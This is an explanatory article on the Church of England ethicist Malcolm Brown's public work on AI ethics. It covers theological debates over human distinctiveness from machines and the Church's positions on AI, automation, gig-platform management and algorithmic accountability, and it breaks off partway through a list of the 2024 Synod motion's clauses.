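# Malcolm Brown on the ethics of artificial intelligence

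## Malcolm Brown's role and the Church's part in the AI debate

The Revd Dr Malcolm Brown is an Anglican priest and ethicist. Until he retired, he directed Mission and Public Affairs, the Church of England's national department for social and political questions. He has spoken publicly about the ethics of artificial intelligence since at least January 2018, at first as the Church's senior policy official and more recently as co-organiser of conferences for theologians and people who work on AI. He has nearly always spoken on panels or in seminars and lectures, so his activity is easier to document than his views.

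Brown came to the subject through economics. His early research dealt with ethics and market economics, according to *Being Human* (2021), an event notice from the World Community for Christian Meditation (WCCM). He was a parish priest and industrial missioner (a priest who works among people in their workplaces) in Kent and Southampton, then ran the William Temple Foundation in Manchester for ten years, and then headed a ministry course in Cambridge, according to *Malcolm Brown*, an author profile from Church House Publishing. His books include *After the Market* (2004) and *Tensions in Christian Ethics* (2010).

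Brown was Director by March 2018, when *Leila's Blog 12* (2018), published by CenSAMM, a research centre for the study of apocalyptic movements, gave him that title. He still held it in June 2024, according to *AI, Ethics and Morality Workshop* (2024) from ART-AI, the University of Bath's doctoral centre in accountable, responsible and transparent AI. *Welcome the Rev. Dr. Malcolm Brown* (Markham, 2025) described him as "recently retired" on 8 October 2025, so he left at some point in those sixteen months. The profiles by Markham, ART-AI and Church House Publishing do not give the year he started. The McDonald Centre, an Oxford institute for theology and ethics, listed him as Director of Faith and Public Life for a conference on 10 June 2024, ten days before the Bath workshop. The Church's national policy team has used the name Faith and Public Life in its papers since 2023, so this is most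 likely a newer title for the same job.

Brown has continued to work on AI since retiring. When Markham, dean of Virginia Theological Seminary in the United States, welcomed him there for a six-week residency, he listed AI and technology as Brown's current academic interests. Brown also kept his honorary lectureship at Bath, and in 2026 he helped run two conferences on AI and faith at Lambeth Palace, the Archbishop of Canterbury's London residence.

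### The department and the bishops

At Mission and Public Affairs, Brown led "a small team of specialist ethicists" who advised the Church on public policy and social ethics, according to the biography attached to ART-AI's *Doing right and being good* (2020). The team had to divide its attention between AI and many other subjects. The Church of England's *Mission and Public Affairs related articles*, an index of its news releases, includes Brown's comments on a new system for registering marriages, research with the Child Poverty Action Group on the two-child limit in benefits, and a statement on the government's strategy for integrated communities.

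Unlike most bodies with an opinion on AI, the Church has seats in the legislature. Twenty-six of its bishops sit by right in the House of Lords, the unelected second chamber of the UK Parliament, where they can speak and vote on bills, question ministers and join committees. A bishop can therefore use a church official's advice in a parliamentary speech without anyone lobbying for it.

Bishops were using this route for AI before Brown's first known appearance on the subject. In July 2017 Steven Croft, then Bishop of Oxford, joined the Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. He joined so that the Church would have a voice in the debate, according to the Church Times (2018). *Bishops identify benefits and risks of artificial intelligence* (Church Times, 2017) reported that Croft was one of two bishops who argued that the Church must start considering the technology's implications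 at once.

### What Brown has said about AI

There are nine traceable occasions, and they differ a good deal in what survives.

- 26 January 2018, a public panel on ethics in AI. Imperial College London listed him among the speakers in its announcement. Brown later recalled what seems to be the same evening.
- 6 March 2018, a conversation with the artist Leila Johnston. She recorded it; the written trace is her notice of three sentences.
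- 12 November 2020, a seminar at Bath on what ethics is. An abstract survives.
- 3 December 2020, a second Bath seminar, on the human and the non-human. The abstract is in ART-AI's *The ethics of being human … and the non-human with Dr Malcolm Brown* (2020).
- 14 July 2021, an online talk on AI as threat or promise, known from WCCM's announcement.
- 18 October 2022, a lecture at Lincoln Cathedral. The full text of Brown (2022), in *Just Church?*, runs to nine pages, one paragraph of which concerns AI. The organisers also offered a recording.
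- 20 June 2024, a talk at a Lambeth Palace workshop. ART-AI named him as a speaker and did not summarise what he said.
- 20 January 2026, closing remarks at an interfaith event, again at Lambeth Palace. The recordings collected in ART-AI's *Rewatch the AI Ethics & Faith Event* (2026) include his "Summary & Observations", a slot of fifteen minutes in the day's schedule.
- 16–17 November 2026, a two-day conference at Lambeth Palace. The programme in ART-AI's *AI, Ethics and Faith after Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) has him leading into the workshop session and sharing the closing remarks.

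ART-AI's biography also credits him with contributions to multi-author books on ethics in AI, but gives no titles. The Lincoln lecture is therefore the only written material that is securely in his own words. The two seminar abstracts from 2020 are probably his too, since speakers usually write their own, but ART-AI published them unsigned. The rest consists of organisers' event descriptions, which are good evidence that he spoke but only weak evidence of his views.

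Brown's conversation with Johnston would be the most useful of the early items, because it was about the Church's part in the debate. It was the fourth in a series that she recorded as CenSAMM's artist in residence. According to her posts on CenSAMM's blog, her earlier guests were a philosopher, the technology lead of the Victoria and Albert Museum and the head of a digital think tank, and they discussed why AI makes people anxious, bias in datasets and friction in technology. She and Brown discussed "some of the contributions that religious communities can make" to the ethics of AI, but she does not name those contributions in her notice.

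Brown took up much the same question at Lincoln four years later, by describing two audiences. In 2007 he sat on a panel at the Natural History Museum about whether science and religion could coexist. The mostly young audience ignored him and attacked the scientist beside him for refusing to say that science had disproved all religions. Some years later he joined the panel at Imperial College, made "some basic points from Christian ethics", and found that the audience wanted to keep coming back to them. Brown said this led directly to his teaching doctoral students at Bath. He added that none of those students had objected that a believer has nothing to say to science.

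Brown does not date the Imperial panel, but the January 2018 event fits. Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher then at Bath, was also on the panel, which may be how it led to a post at Bath.

Brown explained the change of mood by saying that, for years, what passed for ethics in research was "a sort of tick-box exercise" to keep everyone happy. He said his academic colleagues now see that the questions their work raises are too large for that, and that the world's great ethical traditions have something relevant to offer. In effect, he is claiming that people who build AI have run out of ethical resources and are looking for more. His evidence is his own impression of an audience that chose to attend and of students who chose a programme with "accountable" and "responsible" in its name. This makes it believable that some technologists will listen to a theologian, but it doesn't show that they end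 up with better answers, and Brown did not say that they do.

Brown's first Bath seminar raised a harder problem. According to the abstract in *Doing right and being good*, ethical questions are often impossible to settle in a way that everyone can accept, which makes it unclear how anyone can discuss ethics for a technology that crosses so many social and political boundaries. The abstract does not offer an answer. Brown might find help in the main argument of his Lincoln lecture, that Anglicanism has centuries of practice at holding rival convictions together without forcing a winner, and that the wider culture could learn from this. He did not apply this argument to AI in the lecture, so the link is an inference.

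### The group, the doctoral centre and the Lambeth Palace meeting

By the end of Brown's time as Director, the Church had several ways to take part in the AI debate, and his involvement is clearer in some than in others.

The first was inside the department. In 2021, WCCM clearly credited him with creating "a hub" there to explore the ethical challenges of AI, robotics and big data, though it did so as an organiser introducing a guest. WCCM did not mention who belonged to the hub or what it produced. Given the size of the team, it was probably a few people with other duties.

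The link with Bath is much better documented. The University of Bath's *Bath trains new generation of leaders in accountable, responsible and transparent AI* (2019) announced the doctoral centre on 21 February 2019 as one of sixteen new AI training centres in the UK. The centre planned to take at least sixty PhD students from AI, engineering, social science and policy, so that the people deciding whether, when and how to use AI would understand more than the technology. Brown taught ethics to these students. WCCM called him a partner in the centre and mentioned this alongside "his work on behalf of the church", which sounds more like a personal role than a formal agreement between the university and the Church.

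That teaching led to the three Lambeth Palace conferences, which Brown organised with Charles Larkin, director of research at Bath's Institute for Policy Research. The June 2024 workshop dealt mainly with Christian theology. Brown and Larkin added Jewish and Islamic speakers in January 2026 because interfaith perspectives on AI had received relatively little attention, according to ART-AI's *AI Ethics & Faith Event at Lambeth Palace* (2026). Harris Bor, a barrister and rabbi, and Ramon Harvey, a scholar of Islam, spoke alongside a patent attorney, an executive from the accountancy firm KPMG, and Croft. The first day of the November 2026 conference was about *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's May 2026 encyclical on AI. On the second day, participants were to work on a policy brief about what faith communities must do "to create technologically literate citizens with agency". ART-AI's *News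 & Insights* later described the two days as successful.

St John's College, Durham's *Androids, AI, and Archbishops* describes an earlier meeting on AI and ethics at Lambeth Palace on "Wednesday 3 November". The college gives no year, but 2021 is likely because 3 November fell on a Wednesday that year and the references to Zoom and to people "shielding" from infection suggest the pandemic. The Archbishop of Canterbury attended, with Roman Catholic and Church of England bishops, senior Methodists and Church policy advisers. They discussed the future of work under automation, AI and racial bias, and responsible regulation.

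In a demonstration, David Wilkinson, the college's principal, steered a telepresence robot around the room from his office in Durham. He said that it felt "much more incarnational" than a video call, meaning closer to being there in the flesh. Praminda Caleb-Solly, whose company Robotics for Good supplied the robot, spoke of similar devices helping people who need care to keep living at home.

Equipping Christian Leadership in an Age of Science, a research project at St John's, organised the meeting. Brown's department was a partner in the project, but the college's account does not name him, and it is unknown whether he planned the meeting, spoke at it or attended.

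### Why listen to a church?

None of this activity answers the obvious objection that a church has no technical competence in AI and no special right to be heard on it. *Three cheers for Magnifica Humanitas*, a recent essay from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, sharpens the objection about the right to be heard, though its author broadly welcomes the Pope's support. The author asks whether people outside the Catholic faith can trust the Church on human dignity when its teaching on abortion and homosexuality is controversial. The Pope also bases this dignity on the belief that God made humans in his own image, which unbelievers reject. The author's own view, given in the subtitle, is that human uniqueness "doesn't need a theological foundation". If that is right, the churches are useful allies, but the argument does not require any premise they bring.

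Brown has a good reply to the question of the Church's competence, though he gave it at Lincoln without AI in mind. He was describing the method of William Temple, the wartime Archbishop of Canterbury, who published *Christianity and Social Order* in 1942. Temple thought the Church should set out principles and mostly leave their application to others. Those principles should be more specific than telling people to love one another, but the Church should stop well short of claiming divine authority for a particular rate of income tax. He consulted John Maynard Keynes on economics. In this method, theologians work with people from many other disciplines and defer to specialists in their own fields. Brown called the result, at its best, "evidence-based ethics". A church that works this way does not need to know how to train a neural network, provided it listens to people who do.

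Brown acknowledged that Temple's approach had drawbacks. He said the theologians in such discussions grew timid over the years, and church reports ended up repeating other people's views with an apologetic theological appendix. He also conceded that the equal place Temple assumed for theology "is harder to justify today".

University of Oxford's *Faith meets code* (2026) goes further and asks whether society can safely exclude theology from AI ethics. The usual argument for including it is that technical skill does not settle what a technology is for. "Technology is not value-neutral," said Simon Cross, a priest and technology ethicist, in Christian Today's *Church leaders urge national debate on AI's impact on work and dignity*. Somebody's values go into every AI system, and engineers have no more authority over values than anyone else. Brown and Larkin add that, in their experience, AI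 practitioners at their workshops were open to theology, and in the organisers' view such people benefit from "serious engagement with pre-modern traditions of thought".

These replies justify listening to the Church, but no more than to a mosque, a synagogue or a philosophy department. The Church's twenty-six reserved seats in Parliament rest on constitutional history, and the replies do not justify them. Brown claims about as much for the Church as the replies support. At Lincoln he said that it is neither a supreme moral authority over governments nor the owner of all human wisdom, and when he spoke of AI he credited "the great ethical traditions of the world". The wider guest list of 2026 is consistent with that view.

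### The Lords debate of June 2026

The Church made its most prominent use of those seats after Brown had retired. On 5 June 2026 Sarah Mullally, the Archbishop of Canterbury (2026), opened a House of Lords debate on the human impact of AI. She asked whether AI makes human life more human, which she broke down into what it means to be human, what gives life purpose, and what truth is. She praised AI for making childbirth safer through automated ultrasound and tools that predict pre-eclampsia. But she called existing regulation "wholly inadequate" for dealing with chatbots that play out scenes of rape and child abuse. She also expected AI agents to push up the number of people aged 18 to 24 who are neither working nor studying, which was already at a record high.

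The speech also shows why the point about competence still matters. The Archbishop told the House that generative AI "cannot tell right from wrong, fact from fiction", and cited a study in which chatbots invented information between 3% and 27% of the time. She named neither the study nor the models. Error rates vary so much between systems and tests, and go out of date so quickly, that a legislator can learn very little about the AI of 2026 from such a range. Her argument about dignity and purpose does not depend on the figure, though her argument about truth relies on it more.

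The speech was close in method to Temple, whom she quoted, in that it offered principles but did not propose a bill. She said un-inventing AI was "not an option". She wanted people, civil society and faith communities to be involved in its development, "at a human pace", and the owners of AI companies to choose its features and limits in the service of others. Anglicans of many kinds draw on Temple, so the similarity is not evidence of Brown's influence, and nothing on record connects him with the debate. The General Synod, the Church's elected national assembly, also passed a motion on AI and work in February 2024, and AI is now a major theme for the Anglican Communion's Science Commission, according to Anglican Communion News Service's *Archbishop of Canterbury leads House of Lords debate on the human impact* (2026).

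## What makes humans distinct from intelligent machines

Brown discussed human distinctiveness in an online talk on 14 July 2021, "Being Human: Reflecting on Artificial Intelligence as Threat or Promise". In its announcement, WCCM said that people's view of themselves is under pressure because some technologies now seem cleverer than humans and seem to "know more about us than we know about ourselves". WCCM asked how we should think about the human person so that machines do not take over the things we cherish.

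No recording or transcript of the talk has surfaced, so Brown's answer is undocumented. The question itself is known only in the organiser's wording.

### Machines that seem cleverer than people

Intelligent machines lower the standing of humans only if human worth rests on superior intelligence and machines now match or exceed human intelligence. Anyone who rejects the first premise can accept the second without concluding that humans are worth less.

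That matters more than it did in 2021, because machines have become much harder to dismiss. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to settle since 1859. The month before, OpenAI had released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Dan Kagan-Kans reported in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026) that a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. The committee added, in Douglas, Gross and colleagues' *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind the proof.

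In June, Archbishop Mullally told peers that "the human ability to think and create surpasses the capabilities of AI" (House of Lords, 2026). As a general claim about thinking, this is no longer true in mathematics. But her view of human dignity does not depend on it. Earlier in the speech, she had said that dignity comes from God and that people have it partly because of their weaknesses and limits. On that view, a cleverer machine does not reduce anyone's dignity.

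Other Christian writers reserve intelligence for humans by denying that computers have any. In *The Theology of Artificial Intelligence lecture*, Davison (2025) told school students that computers do things that we do by being intelligent, without being intelligent themselves. He compared AI to drawing a line through a chart of children's heights and weights. The line has two adjustable numbers, and ChatGPT has something like 200 billion. This is a fair sketch of how developers train a model, but it doesn't show that computers lack intelligence. A biologist could describe a brain as cells adjusting their connections, and that wouldn't show that people can't think.

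Edward Harcourt, the philosopher who wrote the Institute for Ethics in AI's essay on the Pope's encyclical, has a better argument. He says that Nick Bostrom's imaginary robot, which destroys humanity to make paperclips, would be "super stupid" because it would have only what Aristotle called cleverness and could not judge what is worth doing. The mathematics of 2026 fits this distinction fairly well. The Clay Mathematics Institute put the Riemann hypothesis and the full Yang–Mills problem, half of which OpenAI's proof settles, on a list of seven problems it published in 2000, so people had already decided that they were worth solving.

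Still, nobody has shown that machines will never acquire judgement, and plenty of people lack it. Harcourt likens the robot to a recovering alcoholic who breaks out of rehab to reach the off-licence. The alcoholic is worth no less for doing so, and Harcourt would agree, since he thinks people matter to one another in ways that don't depend on their cognitive powers.

### Machines that seem to know people better than they know themselves

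A machine can infer uncomfortable things about people without being cleverer than they are. In a hypothetical case, a phone app uses a woman's sleep times, spending and messages to infer that she is becoming depressed, some weeks before she would say so herself.

Her privacy suffers in an unusual way because she never disclosed the fact and could not have chosen to withhold it. The app may not give her better self-knowledge. It may predict her behaviour more accurately than she can, but she still has to work out whether she is ill, grieving or has good reason to be miserable about her job, and what to do about it. The threat to her freedom depends on who holds the prediction. A doctor might use it to help her, while a retailer might use it to sell her things on her worst evenings. She might also start checking the app before deciding how she feels.

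Harcourt is most worried about that last habit. He welcomes the Pope's call to strengthen each person's "interior freedom" and warns that people who defer too much to AI advice will lose the ability to judge for themselves. Putting a human in the loop does not prevent this if the human approves whatever the system suggests.

ART-AI published an abstract under Brown's name for the June 2024 workshop at Lambeth Palace. Its subject is trust rather than human distinctiveness, but it bears on the problem. He points out that religion and AI both involve trusting what one cannot prove or fully understand, and that people can abuse this trust. He writes that safeguarding failures in religious settings have often arisen when ministers blurred their own role with God's and sought trust in themselves. He suggests applying the same distinction between message and messenger to AI products and the people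 who make them, to find out what, or whom, users are trusting.

He also picks up Baldur Bjarnason's comparison of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, with the techniques of fake spiritualists, who make remarks that would fit almost anyone and let the client supply the rest. If chatbots sometimes work on people in this way, part of their apparent insight comes from the user, and the word "seem" in WCCM's announcement was well chosen. Brown does not draw that conclusion in his abstract, but he asks whether the difference between mainstream religion and charlatanry could help people decide how far to trust a chatbot.

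### What human worth might rest on

Before Britain's AI summit, Simon Cross, who advises the Church on technology policy, argued in *The summit of humanity* that being human in an age of AI means what it has meant for millennia. Christians have never quite agreed on what being human means, and there is no record of Brown endorsing any one of the main accounts.

Burdett (2015) writes in *The Image of God and Human Uniqueness* that Christians have probably most often explained human distinctiveness by a special capacity, usually reason. Christopher Cocksworth, a former Bishop of Coventry, offers a modern version in The Living Church's *AI — Not Made in the Image & Likeness of God*. He says machines can reckon but humans can judge, which involves seeing the whole situation, showing mercy and answering for the result. Cocksworth sat on the Lords committee on AI in weapon systems, which called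 for human control throughout a weapon's life.

The strongest objection to the capacity account is that newborn babies and many people with advanced dementia lack these capacities, yet few people think they are worth less. Burdett defended the account by saying that human abilities, taken overall, were still superior to those of animals and machines. That defence was reasonable in 2015 but is much weaker now, and it never answered the objection about people who lack those abilities.

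Twentieth-century theologians such as Karl Barth and Emil Brunner looked to relationship instead. They held that human beings are what they are because God addresses them, and that their ties with one another are secondary. Burdett adds some evidence that human ties are special. He says that a flight full of chimpanzees from different groups would end in bloodshed, while human strangers fly together all the time. This distinguishes humans from chimpanzees but not from chatbots, which would also be civil to strangers.

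Lord Knight, a Labour peer, told the House of Lords about a Male Allies UK survey of 1,000 boys between the ages of 12 and 16, in which 26% liked the attention they got from an AI companion better than connection with real people. This illustrates a difficulty with the idea that relationships confer worth, since the companion then seems to gain some worth and a person whom everyone ignores seems to lose some. A believer can reply that God still addresses the ignored person and has never addressed the chatbot. This is a good reply, but it makes worth depend very little on human relationships.

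Embodiment seems a more promising distinction because it separates humans from software. People are born, fall ill, touch one another and die, and Christians believe that God took a human body in Jesus. Harcourt quotes Simone Weil's observation that nobody moves about a room in quite the same way with a visitor present as when alone. But dogs also have bodies, and suffer and die in them, so embodiment cannot by itself explain a worth that only humans have.

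Most Christians would say that the belief that God made humans in his image comes before all of this. On this view, everyone has the same worth whatever they can do, and no machine can earn that worth. But few passages in the Bible mention the image, and readers have interpreted it through the concerns of their own time, as Burdett notes. Theologians must therefore choose whether to define it. If they say that it consists in reason or relationship, they face the objections to those accounts. If they leave it undefined, they assert that humans have special worth without saying why, and an unbeliever has no reason to agree.

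Many biblical scholars understand the image of God as a role. In the ancient Near East a king represented his god to his subjects, and the writer of Genesis gave that role to all humanity, which is to rule and care for creation on God's behalf. Because God assigns the role, a machine would not gain it by becoming more capable. Burdett concedes that beavers make wetlands where fish thrive and that robots can help the sick, but he says that beavers act locally and robots depend on humans to set them going. At the 2024 workshop, where he and Brown were on the same panel, he extended the idea to AI, which he included among the things humans must guide to their proper end. AI probably threatens this account of the image least, though the account still depends on believing that God gave humans the role.

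### A case without theology

Harcourt tries to do without that belief. He borrows from the philosopher Cora Diamond's paper "Eating Meat and Eating People". Everybody objects to eating people even when they are already dead, so killing cannot be the only thing wrong with it. People also give one another names instead of numbers, and they treat a corpse with solemnity although its intelligence has gone, whereas they treat a robot that has stopped working as rubbish. Harcourt thinks that these "modes of response" are part of human biology and come before any theory. He sees religion, including the doctrine of God's image, as an attempt to give them a more definite shape.

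This account covers the baby, the person with dementia and even the dead, which the capacity account does not. Its weakness is that it depends on how people respond, and people have begun to respond to machines. Harcourt opens with a robot half marathon in Beijing, where the crowd cheered the winner. If such responses spread, either machines become special too, or something besides the response makes it appropriate towards a human but mistaken towards a robot. Harcourt does not say what that would be. He also says that hostile ideologies can weaken people's recognition of one another, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that this recognition is "hard-wired".

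A theologian can at least say what distinguishes humans from machines, though only believers will accept the answer. Harcourt need not disagree with the University of Oxford scholars who want to keep theology in AI ethics, since he denies only that human worth depends on theology.

### Brown on Darwin and on weapons

Brown had written about an earlier blow to human status long before his talk. According to *Darwin in Sunday School* (Rodgers, 2008), the Church put his essay "Good religion needs good science" on its website on 15 September 2008, ahead of the bicentenary of Charles Darwin's birth. The essay is not about AI, but Brown signed it and said in it what he thought was special about people.

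Brown wrote that when a big new idea arrives, people easily feel that every old certainty is under attack. Christian Today's *Time to 'think again' on Darwin, says Church of England* quotes him as saying that the Church had made that mistake with Galileo, and that some church people repeated it with natural selection in the 1860s. In extracts in Gentle Wisdom's *The Church of England's apology to, or for, Darwin*, he attributed much of the hostility to the "yuk factor", an emotional recoil from the idea of descending from apes. He gave the critics some credit, because they might have glimpsed how others would misuse the theory to justify racism and neglect of the weak.

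Brown wrote in an essay addressed to Darwin that the Church of England "owes you an apology for misunderstanding you", and many reporters took this for the apology itself. The Church said that the essay reflected its position but was not an official apology, according to Scientific American's *Better late than never?*. Its press office called the essay "a personal view" in the notice that became Independent Catholic News' *CoE to mark Darwin bicentenary*. As a personal view, the essay is better evidence of Brown's thinking than a departmental paper would be.

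Cavanagh (2008) reported in *Church of England to Darwin* that Brown saw no conflict between evolution and the belief that God created humans. Brown wanted Christians to stress "the human capacity for love, for altruism, and for self-sacrifice". He also said that humanity had acquired the ability to reflect, imagine, and reason from the known to the unknown, and he objected to "thin concepts of rationality" that reduce reason to material self-interest.

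Brown distinguishes humans from machines by their capacities, so newborn babies, who do not yet have those capacities, count against his account. Reasoning from the known to the unknown, one item on his list, is now a weaker distinction, because a system that proves an open conjecture does this too. Self-sacrifice is a stronger one, since it is hard to see what a chatbot would be giving up. It is unclear whether Brown would draw up the same list today.

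Burdett compares the challenge from Darwin, who narrowed the gap between humans and animals, with the challenge from computing, which is narrowing the gap between humans and everything else. This comparison need not be read as advice to the Church not to panic about AI, because Darwin was explaining something that had already happened, whereas companies choose which AI systems to build. The Church can object to an AI product without repeating the mistake it made about Darwin's theory.

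Brown's closest statement of what a machine lacks is in a chapter on AI weapons that he wrote with others, in a book edited by Power and Savin-Baden (2026). According to the abstract of *Jus in Bello* (2025), the just war tradition, which concerns the ethics of when and how to fight, is meant to guide a human user. Once AI replaces that human, "this moral capacity cannot be taken for granted". Brown and his co-authors want designers to build the user's moral character into the weapon, because neither the arms market nor utilitarian reasoning will put it there. They accept that AI could make some weapons more discriminating and proportionate. Cocksworth thinks that handing such responsibility to a machine denies our humanity. Judging by its abstract, Brown's chapter makes the narrower claim that we should not assume a machine has this moral capacity.

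## Work, automation and responsibility for algorithmic decisions

Brown helped to write a chapter on machines that fight, but nothing by him on machines that replace or manage workers has surfaced. This is surprising, since he is a former industrial missioner and Church House Publishing lists a book he wrote with Paul Ballard, *The Church and Economic Life*.

The closest Brown comes to this subject is in the acknowledgements of *Just Work* (Bickley and Ridpath, 2021), a report for the Christian think tank Theos, where he is thanked for commenting on a draft and joining the roundtables. Bickley and Ridpath thought that prophecies of mass job losses through automation in the UK were "probably unfounded", and that people could deploy technology in more or less humane ways. Brown may or may not have agreed with them.

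### The staff note of 2023

The fullest staff statement on AI and work from Brown's time as Director is the Church of England's *The Future of Work* (GS 2320B), a four-page note to the General Synod. William Nye, the Synod's Secretary General, signed it in June 2023 as background to a motion from the Diocese of Oxford. The motion was on the Synod's agenda for July 2023. The November 2023 agenda listed it as contingency business, to be taken if there was a gap in the schedule, and members debated it in February 2024.

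Brown was in office throughout. Fulcrum's *Bloom Review* (2023) gave his title as Director of Faith and Public Life in April 2023, and he still held it in June 2024. Nye describes that team's activities in some detail, including its seat on the advisory group of ReWage, an alliance of academics who study employment, and its partnership in the Bath doctoral centre, so someone on the team probably drafted at least part of the note. It could have been Brown, but the note doesn't name him.

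Nye warns that "generalisations are almost sure to be wrong" about technology, but he suggests, as a generalisation, that it is probably wisest to treat AI, machine learning and robotics as tools with many applications and to concentrate on how the economy deploys them. He thinks the ethical problems are more acute in the implementation than in the technology itself. He also worries that technology changes much faster than society can reflect on it. Broadly agreed principles for applying technology to work would help, because nobody would have to start from nothing each time a new product arrived.

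### The carer and the chatbot

Nye gives an example from social care. Many housebound people are lonely, and their carers already have little time to talk to them. A company offers a chatbot that can provide something like conversation. Whoever pays for the care then assumes that the chatbot meets the client's social needs and, because the industry lacks money, shortens the visits. The carer is left with the work that robots do badly, such as washing people and bandaging ulcers.

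Suppose a carer spends 20 minutes of a 30-minute visit washing and dressing a client and 10 minutes chatting. Once the client has a chatbot that works as advertised, the agency cuts the visit to 20 minutes. If travel is ignored, the carer now makes three visits an hour instead of two. She used to spend 40 minutes of each hour on physical tasks and 20 on conversation, and now she spends all 60 on physical tasks.

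Nye leaves aside whether talking to a machine is equivalent to human contact. The client's loss depends on the answer, but even if the chatbot is excellent company, the carer has lost the part of her job that most needed a human being.

If the agency instead kept the 30-minute visit and the client used the chatbot in the evenings, the client would gain some company and the carer would lose nothing. The care robots that Praminda Caleb-Solly described would work in roughly this way, offering support on request at any hour, according to St John's College, Durham. The example supports Nye's claim about deployment, since the same device can do good or harm depending on the rota.

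However, social and financial pressures shape the agency's options. Simon Cross, who later worked in the same team, says in Anglican Ink's *Renewed call for national conversation on AI and the Future of Work* (2025) that society shapes how tools are "invented, adopted and exploited". An agency with no money will look for a chatbot that saves staff hours, which gives companies that want its business a reason to design and sell one. By the time a care manager considers the 30-minute visit, the product and the budget already make cutting it more likely. Ownership also matters because a "small, privileged group" almost exclusively decides where the AI industry is going, according to Fremont-Brown (2025) in *AI and the Future of Work*.

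Some of the harm also happens before an AI system is deployed. Steven Croft, whose diocese brought the motion, told the Synod about "ghost work", in which people in developing countries label data for chatbots, often for low wages (Church of England, 2024). A care agency could use the finished chatbot responsibly without helping these workers.

Nye writes that digital platforms have made possible a shift of power from workers to companies. This is at odds with his view of technology as a set of tools, because a platform's software often manages the workers, and nobody can deploy it kindly without redesigning it. Nye's emphasis is also hard to reconcile with Brown's chapter on weapons, where Brown asks designers to build in moral character, so the note may not be a reliable guide to Brown's position.

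### Who answers when the software is the manager

Nye set out the five principles that the Oxford motion asked the Synod to endorse. They come from Fairwork, a project at the Oxford Internet Institute that scores digital labour platforms, which are companies that arrange work through an app or website.

- **Fair pay** is a decent income after work-related costs, paid on time.
- **Fair conditions** means that the platform protects workers from the risks of the job.
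- **Fair contracts** are clear, and they do not stop workers from seeking redress.
- **Fair management** covers the decisions that platforms make about workers.
- **Fair representation** gives workers a collective voice, and the platform should be prepared to negotiate with them.

Fairwork covers algorithms under its principle of fair management. A platform must give workers its reasons for decisions such as disciplinary action or "deactivation", which locks a worker out of the app, and workers must be able to appeal. The platform's use of algorithms must be transparent and lead to equitable outcomes. For example, a courier whose account is deactivated could find out that the software had flagged her for late deliveries, and explain to someone that the restaurant had been slow.

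Few platforms came close to meeting all five principles. Of the 12 companies that Fairwork surveyed in the UK in 2023, one scored 8 out of 10 and four scored 0, according to the Church of England note. So at least a third earned no points for management, including for giving reasons, hearing appeals or explaining their algorithms, although a missing point can also reflect missing evidence.

Fairwork's later figures are not directly comparable. Workplace Insight's *Online gig economy is failing to meet even the most basic labour* covers Fairwork's 2025 ratings of 16 online platforms worldwide, most of which failed to uphold basic standards. These platforms offer remote work, including the data labelling Croft complained about, so the ratings do not show whether British taxi and delivery firms have improved. The Oxford Internet Institute, which has rated 716 companies in 40 countries since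 2018, still lists "opaque algorithmic management" among workers' common difficulties.

Nye states the management rule without arguing for it. The argument below is a reconstruction of what the rule seems to need. Accountability here means the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision, hear a challenge to it and correct it if it is wrong.

1. Anyone who makes a decision that could cost a person their livelihood owes that person an explanation, a hearing and, if the decision was wrong, a remedy.
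2. Handing the decision to software does not cancel this duty, because the person affected has just as much to lose.
3. Software cannot discharge the duty alone. It has no money to compensate anyone, and it can reinstate a worker only if its owner lets it.
4. Therefore some identifiable person or body must answer for the decision, and the obvious candidate is whoever chose to let the software make it.

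The second premise is hard to reject, because a company could otherwise escape its obligations by automating them. The third is easier to dispute, because a current AI system could explain a deactivation and listen to an appeal, perhaps more patiently than an overworked manager would. That would help the courier, but the company would still have to honour the outcome and pay for any mistake.

A company can be answerable for an automated decision without being guilty of it. It may therefore have to answer for the decision even if blaming it would be unfair because nobody can fully predict what a system trained on data will do. Similarly, an employer may have to compensate someone its van driver injures, even if it had no reason to expect the crash. A company that saves money by automating its decisions can reasonably bear the cost when they go wrong.

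A company could comply on paper by naming a manager who upholds everything the software does. The manager needs enough time and information to disagree with the software, and the power to overrule it. In the Synod debate, Canon Tim Bull supported the principle that everyone should be able to know how AI systems work, but he was not sure that the Rome Call, a statement on AI ethics, had found quite the right way to do it. Transparency alone is not enough, because the courier needs to know why the software locked her out and whom to ring, not how the model works.

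The argument also doesn't apply to Nye's carer, because no algorithm decided to shorten her visits. The council set a budget, the agency wrote a rota and a company sold a chatbot, and each can blame the other two.

### The Church's 2020 response on data

In its written response to a government consultation in 2020, the Church called efficiency and cost-effectiveness "subsidiary" to the questions of how the public sector's use of data would promote human flourishing and best practice in public bodies. It also stressed public trust and recommended the Nolan principles, the UK's standards of conduct for public office, which include openness and accountability. Church in Parliament's *Data Protection & Digital Information Bill* (2023) records the Bishop of Southwell and Nottingham quoting from the response in a Lords debate on 19 December 2023.

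The bishop applied this to the Department for Work and Pensions, which was piloting machine-learning algorithms to find potentially fraudulent benefit claims. He supported proportionate measures against fraud, but asked how the state could demand people's data without cause, including pensioners' bank account data, and still meet the standards of openness and accountability.

Ranking dignity above efficiency would give Nye's carer some protection, because saving ten minutes would not by itself justify shortening the visit. The ranking is less useful against fraud, where both sides can appeal to human flourishing. The Nolan principles are more useful there because they bind people who hold public office, so a claimant can at least work out who should be held accountable. A courier has no such principles to invoke against a private platform, so Fairwork's rule would help in that case.

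Brown was Director in 2020, but Croft or Cross may well have drafted the response. In it, the Church wrote that it "welcomes any technology that augments human dignity and worth". Croft used almost the same words on 14 November 2020, in the Diocese of Oxford's *A Presidential Address to the Oxford Diocesan Synod, November 2020* (2020). Cross was then Croft's research and parliamentary assistant.

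### The Synod motion and the charge of hypocrisy

In the same address, Croft proposed the motion that eventually reached the General Synod. He was responding to Proposition 22, a Californian ballot measure that let companies such as Uber keep treating their drivers as contractors, without a minimum wage or unemployment benefits. He said Uber and Lyft had spent more than $200 million on the campaign to pass it.

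His draft had three parts. By the time the Synod passed the motion in February 2024, "overwhelmingly" and on a show of hands according to the Church of England, it had five. Members:

- affirmed the dignity and value of purposeful work, "whether paid or unpaid", as a significant part of human flourishing;
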